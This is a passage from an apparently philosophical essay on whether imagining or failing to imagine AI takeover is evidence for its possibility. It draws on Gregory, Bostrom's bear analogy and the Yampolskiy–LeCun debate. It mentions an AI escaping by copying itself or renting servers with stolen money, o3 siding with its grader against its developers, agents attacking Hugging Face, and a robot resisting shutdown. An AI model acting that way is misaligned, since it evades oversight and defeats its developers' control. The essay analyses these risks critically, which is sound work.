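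Murphy and Cutter can both be right, because Murphy counts the verdicts of actual people and Cutter is concerned with ideal conceivability. We can also fill in Murphy's table for an ideal reasoner. Suppose this reasoner conceives of all 70 possible propositions and of 5 impossible ones that concepts alone don't rule out, such as that water contains no hydrogen. Then 70 of the 75 propositions the reasoner conceives of, or 93 per cent, are possible. The 25 it finds inconceivable are all impossible, so its judgements of inconceivability are always right.

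These numbers rest on the assumption that the ideal reasoner can conceive of everything possible. Cutter makes a similar but weaker assumption, that whatever is true is conceivable in principle. He finds this plausible but admits that the world may have fundamental properties that no mind could form an idea of. In his argument he therefore uses narrower versions of the assumption, such as that every truth of physics is conceivable.

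A sceptic who finds machine desire inconceivable needs to show that an ideal reasoner would too. Cutter argues that people can sometimes know what an ideal reasoner would find inconceivable, such as 0 equalling 1, or a lump of matter being bright pink wholly because it is round. The lump isn't too complicated to imagine, and we have all the concepts we need, so an ideal reasoner would presumably do no better. But a machine's program is too complicated to hold in mind, and people disagree about what a desire is. Either fact could explain why someone can't conceive of a machine having desires.

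Cutter also has an answer to Mill, who explained inconceivability by habit. There is presumably a psychological explanation of why nobody can conceive of a thing that is red all over and green all over at once, but it gives us no reason to think that such a thing is possible. So a critic who suggests that computer scientists are used to programs that want nothing also has to show that this habit would have left them unable to conceive of a program that wants things even if programs could want things.

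Cutter's method helps sceptics about AI feelings much more than sceptics about AI takeover. A functional desire is like the traffic jam, because we can easily see how steering towards a target could consist in a program's ordinary operations. Losing control to such programs would also consist in ordinary events, such as machines running the power stations and people being unable to take the stations back.

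Cutter's argument doesn't separate machines from people, even on the question of feelings. He says that no arrangement of physical parts, and no computation they perform, could by itself amount to an experience of pink. That applies to nerve cells as well as chips. People do experience pink, so on his view something more must be involved, and his argument gives no reason why machines couldn't have it too.

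### One way is enough

Gregory thinks it should be harder to justify believing that something is impossible than believing that it is possible. A burglar can show that a locked house has a way in by finding one, but someone who says there is no way in has to rule out every door, window and chimney. Human limits can also explain why people fail to conceive of something, as when nobody can imagine a world with hundreds of dimensions.

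But Gregory also has a stricter requirement for successful imagining. Janet works with Clark Kent and imagines him dying before Superman. Later she supposes that Clark *is* Superman and can no longer imagine this, because Clark would have to outlive himself. Gregory calls something *unshakeably imaginable* if people can still imagine it whatever relevant truths they take into account. He argues that this kind of imagining is a good guide to possibility, but that people are much too quick to assume they have achieved it.

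Gregory was writing about what the natures of things permit, but we can apply the same test to forecasts by including truths about engineering. Suppose somebody imagines an AI escaping by copying itself onto thousands of home computers, then learns that the model is far too big for a home computer to run. They can no longer imagine the escape in that form, so they might imagine the AI renting servers with stolen money instead. They then have to account for how the server company checks its customers.

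The idea of a harmless superintelligence has to pass the same test. Someone might imagine a superintelligence that wants only what its developers want, then learn that training taught OpenAI's o3 to side with its grader against what it believed the company's leaders wanted. They can still imagine an obedient superintelligence, but they now have to include some way its developers avoided or corrected this problem.

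Gregory points out that the test won't help someone who firmly believes that Venus is Mars. They will never think to suppose that the two are different planets, so they will go on imagining something impossible. In the same way, people on either side of the AI debate may not think of the facts that would rule out what they imagine, so they would do better to let an opponent choose the facts.

### What each side has to prove

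The two sides often argue past each other because they are defending claims of different strengths.

| Claim about takeover | Who needs it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | Anyone answering a proof that it is impossible | One way it could happen, checked against the facts |
| It is probable | Anyone forecasting it | Evidence about the goals AI systems acquire, what they can do and how well people can stop them |
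| It is impossible | Anyone arguing from what programs are | A reason that rules out every way it could happen |
| It is improbable | Anyone who thinks precautions are a waste of money | Evidence of the same kind as for "probable", pointing the other way |

Someone who wants precautions has to show that takeover is more than barely possible, but not that it is probable. Danaher suggests that nobody should worry about an infinitesimal risk of extinction, while a risk of 5 or 10 per cent may be worth taking seriously because so much is at stake. We can't tell whether the risk is anywhere near 5 per cent from whether we can imagine a takeover.

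Careful arguments for danger don't rely on imagination alone. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the standard argument and then lists gaps in it. The argument begins with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is *likely* to be goal-directed, for example because such systems would be valuable to businesses. One gap, described on the AI Impacts blog, is that "goal-directed" may mean different things at different steps. The kind of goal-directedness that businesses would pay for may not be the kind that implies "a zealous drive to control the universe". A reader who already imagines a machine with that drive may not notice that the argument supports only the kind of goal-directedness businesses would want.

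Sceptics can make a similar mistake. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk as a whole because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily. That danger would remain even if someone proved that no AI could take over on its own initiative.

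Some pessimists also make claims of impossibility, which deserve the same scrutiny as the sceptics'. Koçak and colleagues analyse an argument that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made on the Lex Fridman podcast, where he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever without any bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. He added that the system could rewrite itself and keep some of its code elsewhere, so nobody could be certain how it would behave.

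The comparison with perpetual motion makes this conclusion sound more certain than it is, because no known law rules out safe software the way a law of physics rules out perpetual motion. Much of Yampolskiy's case is an induction from the bugs in past programs. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could *guarantee* safety, but people fly in planes without a guarantee. On the same podcast, LeCun claimed only that the risks are manageable. He expected, for example, that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative AI systems much as spam filters block junk mail. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement between Yampolskiy and LeCun mainly to two questions that don't depend on what anyone can conceive of: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

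### Who is projecting human psychology

Each side accuses the other of imagining a human and calling it a machine. Pinker thinks people who fear a takeover are picturing an aggressive man. *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* says that popular discussions of AI use vague ideas about minds, and compares relying on them to explore the subject to sailing by old maps marked "here be dragons". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists things that encourage people to see a mind in a machine, including fluent language, an emotional tone, a pair of eyes and decades of science fiction.

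Bostrom makes the opposite accusation. In a passage Danaher quotes, he says that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals", such as making paperclips. On this view, optimists are the ones who project, expecting a very intelligent machine to be reasonable and kind because they are thinking of a very wise person. The accusation fits Franzen quite well, since he expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to value humanity. It also fits LeCun's brilliant assistant, which he describes as a member of staff.

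However, expecting a machine to have a human trait isn't always projection. Danaher has some sympathy for the view that intelligence and goodness go together. He reasons that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them. The step from discovering moral truths to acting on them needs more support, since a con artist may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. But the argument gives a reason to expect the machine to be good.

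We can often tell whether someone is projecting by asking why they expect an AI to have a trait. If they expect it to hate humanity because slaves hate their masters, they have to explain why an AI would resent its position. Russell's coffee robot needs no such explanation, because it resists being switched off only so that it can deliver the coffee. Similarly, it is a mistake to expect an AI to be kind just because the cleverest people one knows are kind, but reasonable if its developers trained it to be kind and tested whether the training worked.

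*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) points out that developers deliberately design AI systems to mimic people. This weakens the accusation of anthropomorphism on both sides. It is a mistake to expect a thunderstorm to hold a grudge, but a language model learned from the writing of people who hold grudges, forgive one another and help strangers. It may well reproduce some of that behaviour, whether or not it has anything like a human mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face encouraged one another much as a human team would. Human behaviour is also varied enough that optimists and pessimists can both find what they expect in it.

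### A bear's book about superbears

In 2014 Bostrom took questions from the public on Reddit. In the most popular one, a reader asked why his guesses about superintelligence should be any better than a bear's guesses about superbears. The reader imagined a bear writing a book in which superbears had bigger claws and more strength. The bear could draw only on itself, so it would never think of a human being. A chimpanzee philosopher would likewise imagine superchimpanzees with enormous sticks for collecting ants, and wouldn't realise that they might have no interest in eating ants.

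In *Science AMA Series*, Bostrom largely conceded the point. He thought it "quite possible and even likely" that present ideas about superintelligence were very naive. He said people still had to do their best without being overconfident, and should avoid building their current misconceptions permanently into a superintelligence. He said that keeping moral growth possible was one of the main challenges in controlling superintelligence.

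Other readers doubted the comparison. One objected that bears can't imagine superbears because, unlike people, they can't reason. This reader preferred the comparison of Alexander Graham Bell trying to imagine a smartphone. Bell would have missed a great deal, but not for lack of intelligence. Another pointed out that people imagined flying machines thousands of years ago, and that physics now limits what we should take seriously. But this reader also wondered whether our physics might be as crude as a chimpanzee's understanding of its stick. The original questioner replied that people may be clever enough to see that a higher level of intelligence exists, but not to see what lies beyond it.

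The bear analogy is a problem for anyone who makes detailed predictions, whether they describe a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips or one that patiently tutors every child. It is less of a problem for general predictions. The bear would be wrong about how superbears fight and probably about what they want, but it would be right to predict that much cleverer animals might take most of its forest. A second bear would make a worse mistake if it argued that an animal with small teeth and no claws couldn't possibly threaten bears, just because the bear couldn't conceive of how such an animal would win.

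The bear comparison shows that not knowing a superior mind's methods is a poor reason to feel safe from it. It doesn't show that people will end up in the bears' position, because the questioner chose animals that had already lost out to a cleverer species. Both sides also have a reason to be less confident if they don't know the mind's aims.

### Equal and unequal discounts

Both sides should give little weight to how vivid or absurd a scenario feels. People can imagine a coin landing on its edge about as clearly as landing on heads, but it almost never lands on its edge. People who find a takeover easy to conceive may all have watched the same films, so their agreement adds as little evidence as agreement among the Cartesians did.

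Some scenarios are also easier to imagine because more people have worked on them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly publications that develop the sceptical case rigorously and systematically, while Bostrom and others have written books on the danger. A reader who finds a catastrophe easier to picture than an uneventful future may just have read more about catastrophes. The imbalance is smaller in the podcast interviews, where Koçak and colleagues found 38 causal mechanisms on one side of the debate about existential risk and 32 on the other.

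The discount should be smaller when somebody has found a specific method and checked it. Suppose a bank asks its staff to think of ways into its vault. If one of them finds a way that works, a professional thief could use it too. But a thief might also succeed where all of them fail, and the better the thief, the less the staff's failure should reassure the bank. Similarly, if people can find a workable route to takeover, an AI that plans better than they do could presumably find it too.

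A method that works counts for more than a failure to think of one, and this doesn't always favour the pessimist. If engineers find a method of controlling AI that holds up under serious attack, they have shown that control is possible against attackers of that ability, even if Yampolskiy can't see how anyone could guarantee it forever. But even a working method doesn't show what will happen. Engineers who could control an AI may not take the trouble, just as a thief who could open a bank's vault may not try this year.
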